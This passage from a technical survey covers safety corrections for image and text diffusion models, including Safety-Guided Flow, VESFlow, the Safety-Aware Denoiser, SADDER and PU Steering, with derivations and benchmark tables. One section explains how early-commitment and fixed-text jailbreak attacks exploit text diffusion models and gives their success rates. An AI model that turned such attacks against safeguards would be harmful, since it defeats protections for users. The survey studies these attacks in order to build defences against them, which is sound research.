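Ban and colleagues' recommended window, steps 5 to 15, was also designed for a different purpose, removing an object while keeping the rest of the picture. For one pair of prompts, removal took about ten steps when the negative prompt began at step 1 and about four when it began at step 6, so the object disappeared at about the same point either way. Removal failed when the negative prompt began after step 11. In a larger test on captions from six datasets, GPT-4V judged that the object was gone in 54% of cases with the limited window and 63% with the negative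 prompt on throughout. Human judges gave figures of 65% and 80%. (The table's caption labels the two columns the other way round, but the ratios printed beside them fit only this reading.) GPT-4V also judged the limited window's picture closer to the original in 83% of comparisons, but for a safety filter, that similarity may not justify the lower removal rate.

The two approaches also conflict less than "early" and "late" suggest once their windows are put on the same scale. If the 30 steps are evenly spaced, steps 5 to 15 run from about t = 0.85 to t = 0.5, and Safe Denoiser's window covers roughly the first seven steps. Neither approach applies a correction in the second half of sampling. They disagree mainly about the first four or five steps, when a negative prompt cannot yet target the place where its object will appear. A blend of whole reference images doesn't need that location,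 because at high noise it pushes the sample away from their overall composition.

### Safety-Guided Flow's critical window

Kim, Kim and Park tried to derive the early window mathematically for Safety-Guided Flow, their potential-based method. They used a tool from robotics called a control barrier function, a function h that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. A controller checks each move and replaces any that would break the constraint with the nearest permitted one. A moving robot needs this check at every moment because it physically occupies every position along its path. Diffusion models that plan robot paths likewise apply the constraint at every denoising step. But a diffusion model outputs only its final sample, so Kim, Kim and Park asked when the correction is necessary.

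They run time forwards, from s = 0 at pure noise to s = 1 at the clean image, and write the guided flow as

dx/ds = f(s, x) + λ(s) ∇M(x)

where f is the model's own motion, M is the potential and λ(s) is the strength of the push. Their assumptions apply in a band around the boundary where |h| ≤ δ:

- The push points towards safety, so that ∇h · ∇M is at least some positive constant m.
- The model's own motion changes h only slowly, so that |∇h · f| ≤ L |h|. (L may vary with time, but a constant is enough to show the argument.)

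By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h · f + λ ∇h · ∇M, which they bound from below by L h + m λ. Solving this inequality up to a deadline s_c gives

h(s_c) ≥ e^{L s_c} h(0) + m ∫₀^{s_c} e^{L(s_c − s)} λ(s) ds

By the theorem, if the right-hand side is at least δ, the sample is safe by a margin of δ at the deadline. The exponential inside the integral gives earlier pushes more weight. With L = 4 and s_c = 0.4, a push at the start has a weight of 4.95, and one at s = 0.3 has a weight of 1.49. The sampler can stop pushing after the deadline if the unguided model never carries a safe sample back across the boundary, which Kim, Kim and Park also assume.

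The proof has a gap because the lower bound L h + m λ follows from the assumptions only while h is negative, meaning the sample is on the unsafe side. On the safe side, the model's own motion may reduce the margin, and the bound becomes −L h + m λ, which gives later pushes more weight. Suppose δ = 0.4 and a sample starts at h = 0.1 with no push. With the same L and s_c, the right-hand side is 0.495, so the theorem guarantees a margin of 0.4, but the assumptions allow a motion that would shrink the margin to 0.02. Kim, Kim and Park also defend their assumption about slow motion by saying that samples reach the boundary near the end of sampling, which fits badly with a theorem about the beginning. The argument does make sense for a sample that is drifting deeper into unsafe territory, since a small early push then avoids the need for a large late one, but the case for an early window rests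 mostly on experiments.

### Experiments that move the window

Kim, Kim and Park varied the window on three sets of nudity attacks, with the prompt filter SAFREE also switched on. They lengthened a window that began at t = 1.0, both at constant strength and with the strength reduced to keep the total correction the same. They also moved a fixed-width window towards the clean end. In every version, attack success was lowest when the correction covered t = 1.0 to 0.8 or 1.0 to 0.6, and rose as the window grew longer or moved later.

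At constant strength, this means that the late pushes made the outputs less safe, possibly because they were too strong. The strength in this test was 0.03, twenty times the 0.0015 used for the paper's main nudity results. With a weaker push, a longer window might not reduce safety.

Stopping early also protects image quality, as tests on ImageNet classes and on a model made to memorise its training images show:

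| Measure | No correction | Throughout | Early only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, FID | 29.77 | 36.81 | 31.81 |
| ImageNet classes, recall | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| Memorised model, 95th percentile of similarity to training images | 0.437 | 0.317 | 0.328 |
| Memorised model, FID | 41.19 | 43.07 | 32.44 |

In the memorisation test, the early window achieved about 90% of the reduction in similarity and gave a better FID than no correction. Stopping sparse repellency early also helped on the ImageNet classes, improving FID by 3.3 points at full strength and 5.5 at the lower strength.

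Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, give a separate reason to reduce guidance near the end of sampling. They studied ordinary classifier-free guidance, which adds a term of the same form as a negative prompt does. They measured the term's divergence, the rate at which it spreads samples apart or squeezes them together. The divergence was small for most of sampling and rose sharply in the last steps, and they prove that it grows without limit as the sample approaches clean data.

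Some results favour later corrections. *SafeCtrl* (2025) suppresses unsafe regions mainly in the later steps, because its detector locates them reliably only then. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) steered a model that generates small photographs towards requested classes. Its accuracy was 90.2% when it steered in the second half of sampling and 24.2% when it steered in the first half. However, it had learned its steering directions near the clean end, so they may have been a poor guide at high noise. In both cases the best time depends on when the steering signal becomes informative. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) notes that the early clean estimate shows the overall layout but lacks fine detail, so a detector of broad content can begin sooner than one that must outline a body part.

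### Models with only a few steps

Many newer image models take few sampling steps, which leaves little room to wait for a signal. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce in one to eight steps what its teacher does in dozens. With four evenly spaced steps, at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, a window from 1.0 to 0.8 contains only the first step, when the input is pure noise.

Without correction, the fast models also produce unsafe images more often than their teachers. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) ran 1,000 explicit prompts through students and their teachers. NudeNet, at its sensitive default threshold of 0.2, flagged 32.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and 24.3% from its teacher. For a student they distilled from FLUX.1-dev, the rates were 32.8% and 25.6%. Running FLUX.1-dev itself for 16 steps instead of 50 raised its rate to 28.1%.

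Distillation also damages the direction that a negative prompt supplies. Ziv and Sharif compared this direction, the difference between the "nudity" prediction and the blank prediction, in fast and slow models. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical directions, was 0.30 between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and its teacher. It was 0.07 between FLUX Schnell and FLUX.1-dev, the nearest public equivalent of Schnell's undisclosed teacher. This is probably because the students learn to imitate an already guided teacher, which changes their prompted prediction much more directly than their blank one. The students are also most sensitive to small changes at high noise, so the most influential step is also the easiest to spoil.

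The first sampling steps have considerable influence on how varied a model's outputs are. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) gave a fast distilled model more varied compositions by letting the slow model it was distilled from take the first step or steps. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) restored variety with a learned adjustment to the distilled model's first step alone.

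### VESFlow: editing the velocity with a classifier

Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, return to the exact correction and estimate it with a safety classifier. Their method, VESFlow, is for flow models, whose velocity on the simplest schedule can be written in terms of the score as

v = −x_t / (1 − t) − t/(1 − t) · ∇ log p_t(x_t)

As in the score version of the theorem, conditioning on a safe result adds ∇ log P(safe | x_t) to the score, so

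v_safe − v = −t/(1 − t) · ∇ log P(safe | x_t)

This is still exact, and all the densities can refer to the user's prompt. To estimate the probability, Choi and Yoon apply a classifier g, which returns the probability that an image is unsafe, to the clean estimate x̂. Replacing P(safe | x_t) with 1 − g(x̂), and taking the gradient with respect to x̂, gives

Δv = t/(1 − t) · ∇g(x̂) / (1 − g(x̂))

The sampler adds λ Δv to the velocity. Since the velocity points from data to noise and the sampler moves the opposite way, this lowers the unsafe score. The denominator makes the correction larger when the estimate looks unsafe, as the unsafe odds do in the theorem.

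The factor t/(1 − t) shrinks towards the clean end but is infinite at t = 1, where sampling starts. The exact correction stays finite there. In pure noise, it is the difference between the average of all images and the average of the safe ones. The infinity comes from taking the gradient with respect to x̂ instead of x_t. In pure noise, x̂ hardly depends on x_t, and including that dependence would cancel the infinity. But this would require backpropagation through the large image network, which VESFlow avoids.

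Choi and Yoon instead cap t in the denominator at 0.95 or 0.99 and add 0.01 to the denominator, which limits the factor at t = 1 to 16.7 or 50. With four evenly spaced steps, the factor falls to 2.9 at the second step. The cap therefore largely determines the strength of VESFlow's correction at the first step.

The tests of VESFlow used a light version of FLUX with eight steps and a MeanFlow model with four. A MeanFlow model predicts the average velocity over a whole step, and VESFlow computes the correction at the start of the step and applies it throughout. The table compares VESFlow with Safety-Guided Flow and Differential Vector Erasure, which steers towards an opposite such as "dressed". The middle columns show attack success rates.

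| Model and method | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, unmodified | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 62.31 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.22 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 61.15 |
| VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 62.07 |
| MeanFlow, unmodified | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 59.95 |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% | 60.50 |
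| Differential Vector Erasure | 57.0% | 33.1% | 68.8% | 64.30 |
| VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 59.98 |

VESFlow has the lowest nudity rates on both models. Safety-Guided Flow does little in so few steps, even with the correction on throughout, which Choi and Yoon also tried. This is partly because its implementation adds fresh noise after each correction, and too few steps remain to remove it. Without that noise, its Ring-A-Bell rate on FLUX was 60.8%. Differential Vector Erasure has the lowest violence rate on FLUX, but at the strength used, it could replace the requested scene with an unrelated one.

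On FLUX, leaving the first step uncorrected raised VESFlow's Ring-A-Bell rate from 26.6% to 58.2%. On MeanFlow, the rate without the first correction was 26.6%, still far below the unmodified model's 70.9%, so correcting the last three steps could produce much of the reduction there. Correcting the first step also caused most of the damage to harmless images. On FLUX with the higher cap and λ = 3, correcting every prompt raised the FID from 62.31 to 67.47, but the FID was 61.47 when the first step was left uncorrected.

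The FIDs in the table look better partly because VESFlow doesn't apply the correction to most harmless prompts. A filter compares each prompt with a list of unsafe terms and turns the correction on only if the similarity exceeds 0.3. When the correction is off, an image takes 0.96 seconds instead of 2.16, about the same as with the unmodified model. But the protection again depends on the list containing the right words. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let 54.4% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks through.

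Needing a classifier has other drawbacks. A nudity classifier doesn't detect violence, and Choi and Yoon found no comparable open violence detector, so they trained their own. The derivation also requires the average of the individual images' scores, but the classifier scores x̂, an average of many possible images, and the two can differ. To avoid a single private photograph, a user would have to build a classifier that recognises it, whereas Safe Denoiser and sparse repellency can use the file itself.

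## Text diffusion models: the same correction for tokens

Diffusion models can also write text. A word can't be slightly blurred, so the most common kind of text diffusion hides words instead of adding Gaussian noise. The model starts with a completely hidden passage and fills it in over many steps. The identity for the safe denoiser holds for any type of noise, so it applies here unchanged. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) uses this identity to steer text away from a reference set of unwanted passages.

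### Masks in place of noise

A text model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In masked diffusion, each token stays visible with probability α_t and is otherwise replaced by a mask, a symbol that stands for a blank. Masking increases from no positions at t = 0 to every position at t = T. The network takes the partly masked passage and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. These probabilities are the denoiser's output, because when each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, the average of the possible clean tokens is the list of their probabilities.

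To move from noise level t to a lower level s, the sampler reveals each masked position with probability (α_s − α_t)/(1 − α_t) and draws its token from the predicted probabilities. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.6, it reveals about a fifth of the remaining masks. Visible tokens normally stay fixed. Yusuf and colleagues tested MDLM, a research model trained on web text, and the more capable LLaDA and Dream, whose samplers have their own rules for choosing which positions to reveal.

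Revealing several positions at once causes an error that even the exact correction can't prevent. Suppose the data consist of four equally common texts, "find dogs", "find balls", "kick dogs" and "kick balls", and only "kick dogs" is unwanted. With both words masked, the unsafe odds are 1/3. The data denoiser gives "kick" a probability of 1/2 and the unsafe denoiser gives it 1, so the corrected probability is

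1/2 + 1/3 × (1/2 − 1) = 1/3

The corrected probability of "kick" is 1/3, which is right because one of the three safe texts begins with "kick". The corrected probability of "dogs" is also 1/3. If the sampler reveals one word and recomputes the correction before revealing the other, it produces the three safe texts equally often. If it reveals both words in one step, it draws them independently and produces the unsafe text "kick dogs" one time in nine.

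### A kernel that counts tokens

The noising kernel for a passage is a product over its positions. If all a visible tokens agree with the clean text x, and m positions are masked, then

q_t(x_t | x) = α_t^a (1 − α_t)^m

The kernel is zero if any visible token differs from x. With α_t = 0.5, the state "A _ C _" has kernel value 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.0625 under the reference "A B C D". Under "A B E D" the value is zero, because the third tokens differ.

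Unlike Gaussian noise, the masking kernel can rule out a reference completely. It gives the same value to every reference that matches the visible tokens and zero to the others. The estimated unsafe denoiser therefore counts the tokens that the matching references have at each masked position. This would work if the visible tokens came from a noised copy of a reference, but they come from the model's own draft, which soon contains a token that none of the remaining references has in that position. If one reference in twenty matches each new token, 1,000 references shrink to 50 after one token, two or three after two, and probably none after three. The comparison also goes position by position, so one extra word at the start of a reference misaligns it with an otherwise identical draft.

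Yusuf and colleagues found that the strict kernel eliminated all the references within a few steps, so they relaxed it. A mismatched token now contributes a factor of α_t γ, and a matching token contributes α_t (1 − γ), where γ is roughly one divided by the vocabulary size, or about 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens. A mismatch therefore lowers a reference's weight without reducing it to zero.

The product over a long passage is still too small to use. With α_t = 0.5, a 256-token reference that agrees at every position has a kernel value of about 10⁻⁷⁷, so the correction is negligible at any practical strength η. Yusuf and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the product by the reference's length. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the per-token factors, here 0.5, which they use for both the reference weights and the estimated odds.

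Length normalisation makes the weights much more even. Suppose 64 of 256 tokens are visible, and one of 1,000 references agrees with all of them while the other 999 agree with none. Without normalisation, the relaxed kernel would give the matching reference almost all the weight. With normalisation, the matching reference gets only 15 times the weight of each other reference, or about 1.5% of the total. The estimated unsafe denoiser then roughly matches how often each token occurs at each position across the whole reference set.

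The size of the correction also no longer reflects the odds that the text is unsafe. When everything is masked, all references fit equally well and the factor per token is about 1, so sampling starts with a weight of η. In the main tests, η was 1 for MDLM and 10 for LLaDA. Without correction, these models produced unsafe text for 38.4% and 19.8% of the test prompts, respectively, or average odds of only 0.62 and 0.25.

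An approximate weight can also produce negative probabilities. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the references give them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. With a weight of 1, the exact formula returns 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. With a weight of 4, it returns −0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. Yusuf and colleagues avoid this by correcting the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescaling, so that for a weight w the new probability of each token is proportional to

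p^(1+w) / p_unsafe^w

At a weight of 4 this gives 0.03, 0.73 and 0.24. At a weight of 1 it gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so it differs slightly from the exact formula even where that formula works. This is the ratio that a fixed-weight negative prompt implies, applied to each token. The total can't become infinite because the vocabulary is finite, but the ratio still favours whatever is least like the references. If no reference has a given token at a position, a tiny constant replaces the token's unsafe probability, and dividing by that constant can raise the token's probability sharply.

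Yusuf and colleagues call the practical method "not a safety certificate". They have no bound on how far it departs from the exact safe denoiser.

### Unsafe continuations

In the tests, MDLM and LLaDA continued sentence openings with toxicity scores of at least 0.8 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect hazardous text, classified the continuations. The correction was active for the first quarter of sampling, and its references came from one of three collections of toxic or unsafe text.

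| Model | No correction | RealToxicityPrompts references | ToxiGen references | BeaverTails references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 38.4% | 32.6% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| LLaDA | 19.8% | 14.8% | 17.6% | 16.0% |

All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 prompts. If there were 500, the largest reduction for each model is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and the differences between reference sets for MDLM amount to four prompts or fewer. The best references came from the same collection as the prompts. Yusuf and colleagues think this helped because the references resembled the text that those prompts elicit, so a defender who can't anticipate the prompts should expect a smaller reduction. On harmless prompts, MDLM's continuations stayed about as close in meaning to the original texts as they were without the correction.

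Adding references reduced unsafe outputs only up to a point. In a separate run, MDLM's unsafe rate fell from 37.8% without correction to 34.8% with 100 references and 31.2% with 1,000, then rose to 32.8% with 5,000. LLaDA's rate also rose between 1,000 and 5,000 references, from 14.6% to 16.2%. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that extra references take weight away from the relevant ones, which fits the nearly flat weights that length normalisation produces.

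Starting the correction after the first quarter of sampling had little effect, and applying it for longer lowered quality without making the text safer. Starting early matters particularly for masked models, because the correction can't change a token that is already visible. Applying it for 64 of LLaDA's 256 steps reduced the model's speed by 18%, while the number of references hardly affected speed.

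### Adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts for text diffusion models exploit the way these models write tokens at many positions at once and fill gaps between existing words. Yusuf and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream. Early-commitment attacks are designed to settle the direction of the reply in the first steps, and fixed-text attacks surround the gaps with wording that the model can't change. A classifier from the HarmBench project judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request. The last two columns show results for requests sent without either kind of attack.

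| Model | Early-commitment attacks succeed | Fixed-text attacks succeed | Plain requests succeed | Plain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 45.6% → 29.6% | 59.5% → 57.4% | 4.6% → 4.2% | 87.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 43.6% → 29.0% | 64.3% → 62.8% | 5.2% → 3.2% | 83.0% → 6.0% |
| Dream-Instruct | 15.4% → 14.8% | 61.7% → 54.8% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 83.2% → 40.7% |

The correction acts in the first steps, so it can disrupt what the model commits to early, but it does not change an attacker's fixed wording. In one example, the prompt laid out a campaign against hiring disabled people, with gaps for the model to fill. With the correction, the model's first objective was about raising awareness of stereotypes, but its second still favoured able-bodied candidates. Llama Guard labelled the result safe, a label Yusuf and colleagues consider partly wrong.

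A simple filter that rejects text another language model scores as implausible was much more effective against fixed-text attacks. It reduced their success rate on LLaDA-1.5 from 64.3% to 14.3%, and adding the correction made no difference. But the filter can leave the user with nothing useful. In the campaign example, it reduced the reply to a single word.

The figures with correction are also optimistic, because each comes from the setting that gave the lowest attack success on the same test. In a follow-up from October 2026, Yusuf and colleagues chose the settings using other prompts, then ran 100 new requests three times each. The correction did not reduce the success of early-commitment attacks, which went from 58.7% to 63.3% on LLaDA-Instruct and from 51.7% to 52.7% on Dream-Instruct. The follow-up also used different references and more sampling steps, so the large reduction in the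 earlier test may depend on its set-up.

### The missing refusals

The fall in refusals is harder to interpret than the attack rates. LLaDA-Instruct refused 87.4% of the plain requests without the correction and 6.6% with it, but it fulfilled hardly any of them in either case. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, its refusals fell from 99.6% to 3.5% while its attack success rate stayed at zero.

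Some of this may be due to the measure. The refusal detector looked for a few dozen phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so it missed refusals worded differently. In the follow-up, phrase matching found refusals in 53.5% of one set of LLaDA's replies to unsafe requests, generated with a newer version of the method. WildGuard, a language model trained to judge refusals, found them in 97.5% of the same replies.

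The references may also have pushed the model away from refusing. They were 1,000 responses by a LLaMA model to harmful requests from HarmBench. Yusuf and colleagues call them harmful completions but don't mention removing refusals. If the LLaMA model refused some requests, those refusals would have been among the texts to avoid. For the follow-up, they filtered refusals out of the references, and the original method barely changed the phrase-based refusal rate on 200 unsafe requests. The rate stayed at 93.7% for LLaDA-Instruct and went from 98.8% to 98.5% for Dream-Instruct. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other settings and the list of refusal phrases also changed.

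The model may also really have stopped refusing and given harmless or useless answers instead, which the HarmBench classifier would count as failed attacks. Llama Guard's results were less reassuring in some tests. On HarmBench requests, with another defence also switched on, Llama Guard flagged 4.6% of LLaDA-Instruct's replies without the correction and 11.8% with it. Yusuf and colleagues suspect that the new style of reply set off false alarms, but say they can't rule out a real loss of safety without human checks.

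A strong correction could do little good here. If 4.6% of replies are unsafe, the average odds of an unsafe reply are about 0.05, but the correction started with a weight of 2, about forty times as large. A correction that strong can disrupt the refusals that were already protecting the model.

### Memorised text

To test memorisation, Yusuf and colleagues fine-tuned MDLM on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 500 or 1,000 passages from the training set as references. They gave the model the first 90% of a training passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the real ending, counting near-matches between ten-word sequences. The overlap was 18.59% without correction and 15.94% at the strongest setting.

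This is a small change for a set of texts that the defender holds in full. But the references and the tested passages were both drawn at random from a large training set. If they were drawn separately, few tested passages were among the references, so the result is little evidence of how well the method protects a reference passage. The quality score doesn't help, because it rises as the output gets closer to the endings that the model is supposed not to reproduce.

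A second test hid random tokens in a training passage and gave the model 10,000 attempts to restore them exactly. With the correction, the share of passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of recovering fell from 62.2% to 11.0% when 10% of the tokens were hidden, and from 99.8% to 81.5% when 5% were hidden. It stayed at 100% when 3% were hidden. The correction made extraction harder when more of the passage was missing, but it did not stop the model from filling in a few gaps for an attacker who already had most of the text.

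### SADDER: correcting only the risky positions

The Safety-Aware Denoiser applies the same weight at every masked position, although most words in an unsafe passage are ordinary. In the follow-up, Yusuf and colleagues add a way to select positions and call the result SADDER. The selection relies on the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes internally for each position.

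Lee and Han (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, had already used hidden states to steer text diffusion. Their method finds the direction that separates harmful responses from safe ones and pushes masked positions towards safer predictions, with a strength that depends on the current draft. Because visible tokens are normally final, the method also turns unsafe visible text back into masks and has the model rewrite it.

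SADDER uses such a direction only to choose where to intervene. Let h_harm and h_safe be the average hidden states of the harmful and safe responses, m the midpoint between them, and v the direction from h_safe to h_harm, scaled to length 1. The score of position l is

s_l = (h_l − m) · v

A positive score means the hidden state h_l is closer to the harmful average than to the safe one. If the harmful average is (2, 0) and the safe average is (0, 0), a state at (1.4, 3) scores 0.4 and a state at (0.7, −2) scores −0.3. SADDER sets a gate a_l to 1 for positive scores and 0 for the rest, and multiplies the correction at each position by its gate.

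The graded version of the theorem, applied to each position separately, shows when this is exact. Let ψ_l(x) be the unsafety score, from 0 to 1, of the clean text x at position l, and let π_l be the average score of the texts that could lie behind the current draft. The corrected probabilities at position l are those of a safe distribution if

η β(x_t) a_l = π_l / (1 − π_l)

and if the unsafe denoiser gives each text a weight in proportion to ψ_l. A yes-or-no gate can hardly match the unsafe odds at every position. A closed gate is exact only if there is no chance that the position is unsafe, and all open gates share one weight although their odds will usually differ.

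Even with perfect strengths, the safe distributions for different positions may not be consistent with each other. A natural overall target multiplies the probability of each text by the product of 1 − ψ_l over all positions l. Let R_l be the product of these factors over every position except l. The target for position l agrees with the overall target exactly when R_l and the token at l are uncorrelated under the safe distribution for position l.

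Suppose that, among the four two-word texts, "kick dogs" counts as unsafe only at its second word. The first position then gets no correction, so "kick" keeps its probability of 1/2, although only one of the three safe texts begins with it. If the sampler reveals the first word first, the correction at the second position still prevents "kick dogs", but "kick balls" comes up half the time instead of a third.

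### Selective correction against running several samples

Both papers also compare their method with Feynman-Kac steering, a particle method that runs several samples together and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. In the first paper, Yusuf and colleagues ran 100 toxic prompts through MDLM. "Best of eight" means generating eight complete texts and keeping a safe one. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

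| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MDLM | 42% | 49.0 | 15 minutes |
| Best of eight | 38% | 51.3 | 2.0 hours |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 8 samples | 32% | 42.6 | 8.7 hours |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 33% | 34.6 | 18 minutes |

Feynman-Kac steering took 29 times as long for about the same unsafe rate. But with only 100 prompts, even the nine-point gap between the Safety-Aware Denoiser and the unmodified model could be due to chance. The lower perplexity may not indicate better writing, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the most likely words even more likely.

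The follow-up used 600 prompts from each of two collections and ran each prompt three times. The table gives the share of unsafe continuations. SADDER with a warm-up corrects every masked position for the first eight of 32 steps and only the selected ones for the next eight. Hidden-state steering adapts Lee and Han's method.

| Method | LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | LLaDA, BeaverTails | Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | Dream, BeaverTails | Network runs per text |
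|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6% | 38.6% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 32 |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32.4% | 27.1% | 33.4% | 22.7% | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 29.9% | 35.9% | 34.1% | 32 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% | 24.4% | 34.7% | 27.7% | 32 |
| Hidden-state steering | 22.4% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% | 55–62 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 18.6% | 24.6% | 20.0% | 256 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 8 samples | 20.6% | 28.2% | 25.1% | 27.8% | 256 |

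Best of eight was safer than the Safety-Aware Denoiser and both versions of SADDER in every column, and it kept the text fluent. Feynman-Kac steering was clearly safer than all three on RealToxicityPrompts but not on BeaverTails. Both methods need eight times as many network runs, plus extra computation to score the candidates, so correcting the denoiser achieves part of the reduction with much less computation. Hidden-state steering had the lowest rate in one column, but its continuations there had a perplexity of 487, compared with 21 for the unmodified model, so much of the text was probably incoherent.

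SADDER had a lower unsafe rate than the Safety-Aware Denoiser only for LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts, but it did less damage to harmless text in all four settings. With the settings from the first column, LLaDA's perplexity on harmless prompts was 17.5 without correction, 18.4 with SADDER and 30.0 with the Safety-Aware Denoiser. Selection may not explain all of this difference, since SADDER's strength η was 100 in that comparison and the Safety-Aware Denoiser's was 3,000.

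A control experiment corrected the same number of positions, chosen at random, to test whether the hidden-state gate picked better ones. For LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts, the gate gave an unsafe rate 3.3 points lower than random choice, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 5.4. On BeaverTails, the difference was 0.7 points and could be chance. For Dream, the gate's unsafe rate was 2.7 points lower on one collection, which could also be chance, and 3.4 points higher on the other. The gate therefore clearly picked better positions in only one of four cases.

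Yusuf and colleagues also tested uniform-state models, which replace tokens with random ones instead of masks and can revise any token at any step. In these models, a reference's kernel value is never zero, because any visible token could be a random replacement. At their best settings, the Safety-Aware Denoiser and SADDER lowered the unsafe rate of a model called UDLM on 300 toxic prompts from 68.5% to 47.4% and 44.5%, respectively. On another model, Duo, they lowered it from 51.3% to 41.1% and 43.0%. Best of eight reached 33.1% on Duo but did not help on UDLM.

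SADDER had little effect on fixed-text attacks. Against early-commitment attacks on Dream-Instruct, the version with a warm-up lowered the success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and Llama Guard also flagged fewer replies as unsafe. However, WildGuard classified 69% of the replies as harmful, up from 66%.

The same version made Dream-Instruct less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its refusal rate on these requests, as measured with WildGuard, fell from 55.5% without the correction to 17.9% with it. On the matching set of unsafe requests, the share of harmful replies rose from zero to 6.9%.

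## What can be proved, and how groups of interacting samples correct the bias

Most of the image methods, like the Safety-Aware Denoiser, have no guarantee once rough estimates replace the true odds. Takagi and Sugiyama try to restore a guarantee with PU Steering, a particle method that uses the whole group of samples to correct an existing guidance rule. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) instead keep each sample inside a set described by a formula.

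### Kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | Methods | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identity for ideal quantities | Safe denoiser theorem, Dynamic Negative Guidance, Signed Rectified Flow | Exact denoisers, exact odds or density ratios, very small steps |
| Convergence as computation grows | PU Steering | Enough samples and references, a classifier that can represent the true posterior |
| Constraint on every sample | Sparse repellency, constricting barrier functions | Shields that don't overlap, or a formula for the safe set and a condition that holds at every step |
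| None for the outputs of the method as run | Fixed negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion, Concept Removal Guidance, safe text embedding guidance, Value Sign Flip, Safe Denoiser, Safety-Guided Flow, VESFlow, Safety-Aware Denoiser, SADDER | – |

An identity gives the ideal correction, but it does not bound the error from replacing the ideal quantities with a trained network and a few hundred files. Takagi and Sugiyama point out that Dynamic Negative Guidance, which estimates the odds from the sampler's own steps, is exact only with exact scores, infinitely many steps and a strength λ₀ of 1. With finitely many steps, its recursion gives the posterior for the whole path so far, not for the current sample alone. With a strength above 1, the target is a sharpened density at each noise level, and these densities need not be noised versions of any single distribution. The method's original image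 experiments used strengths around 5.

A convergence theorem guarantees that the distribution of the samples gets closer to a stated target as computation increases, but any single image may still be unsafe. A constraint on every sample rules out unsafe images but allows the distribution to be distorted.

### A target with adjustable strength

PU Steering aims at the distribution

p_target(x) ∝ p(x) (1 − p(c | x))^λ

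where p(c | x) is the probability that the clean image x belongs to the unwanted class c. At λ = 0 this is the model's ordinary distribution. At λ = 1 it is that distribution conditioned on "not c". Higher values suppress doubtful images more strongly, and as λ grows without limit, only the images least likely to belong to c remain.

For example, an image with a 30% probability of being unwanted keeps 70% of its weight at λ = 1 and 0.3% at λ = 16, before rescaling. An image with a 5% probability keeps 95% at λ = 1 and 44% at λ = 16. If every image were either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, all positive values of λ would give the same safe distribution.

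### Learning the posterior without safe examples

To weight its samples, the method needs an estimate f of p(c | x). An ordinary classifier would need labelled examples of both safe and unsafe images, but the user has only unsafe references. The model can supply unlabelled samples, some safe and some unsafe. Positive-unlabelled learning, the "PU" in the name, trains a classifier from the references and these samples.

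Let π be the share of the model's images that belong to c. Write ℓ(f, 1) = −log f for the penalty on an unwanted image and ℓ(f, 0) = −log(1 − f) for the penalty on a safe one. The training loss is

L(f) = π E_c[ℓ(f, 1)] + E_p[ℓ(f, 0)] − π E_c[ℓ(f, 0)]

where E_c averages over unwanted images and E_p over ordinary samples. The middle term treats every ordinary sample as safe, and the last term takes back the part of that penalty that came from unwanted images. What remains equals the loss of a classifier with full labels.

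Suppose π is 0.25, and a cluster of similar images contains 30% of the unwanted examples and 10% of the model's samples. Unwanted images in this cluster then make up 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% of everything the model produces, which is three quarters of the cluster, so the loss is lowest when f is 0.75 there. If the user wrongly set π to 0.15, the loss would be lowest at 0.45, so the user has to know π or estimate it well.

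PU Steering retrains the classifier with a few updates at each sampling step. The classifier usually takes the clean estimate x̂ as input, because noise hides the differences between the classes.

### Weighting and copying samples

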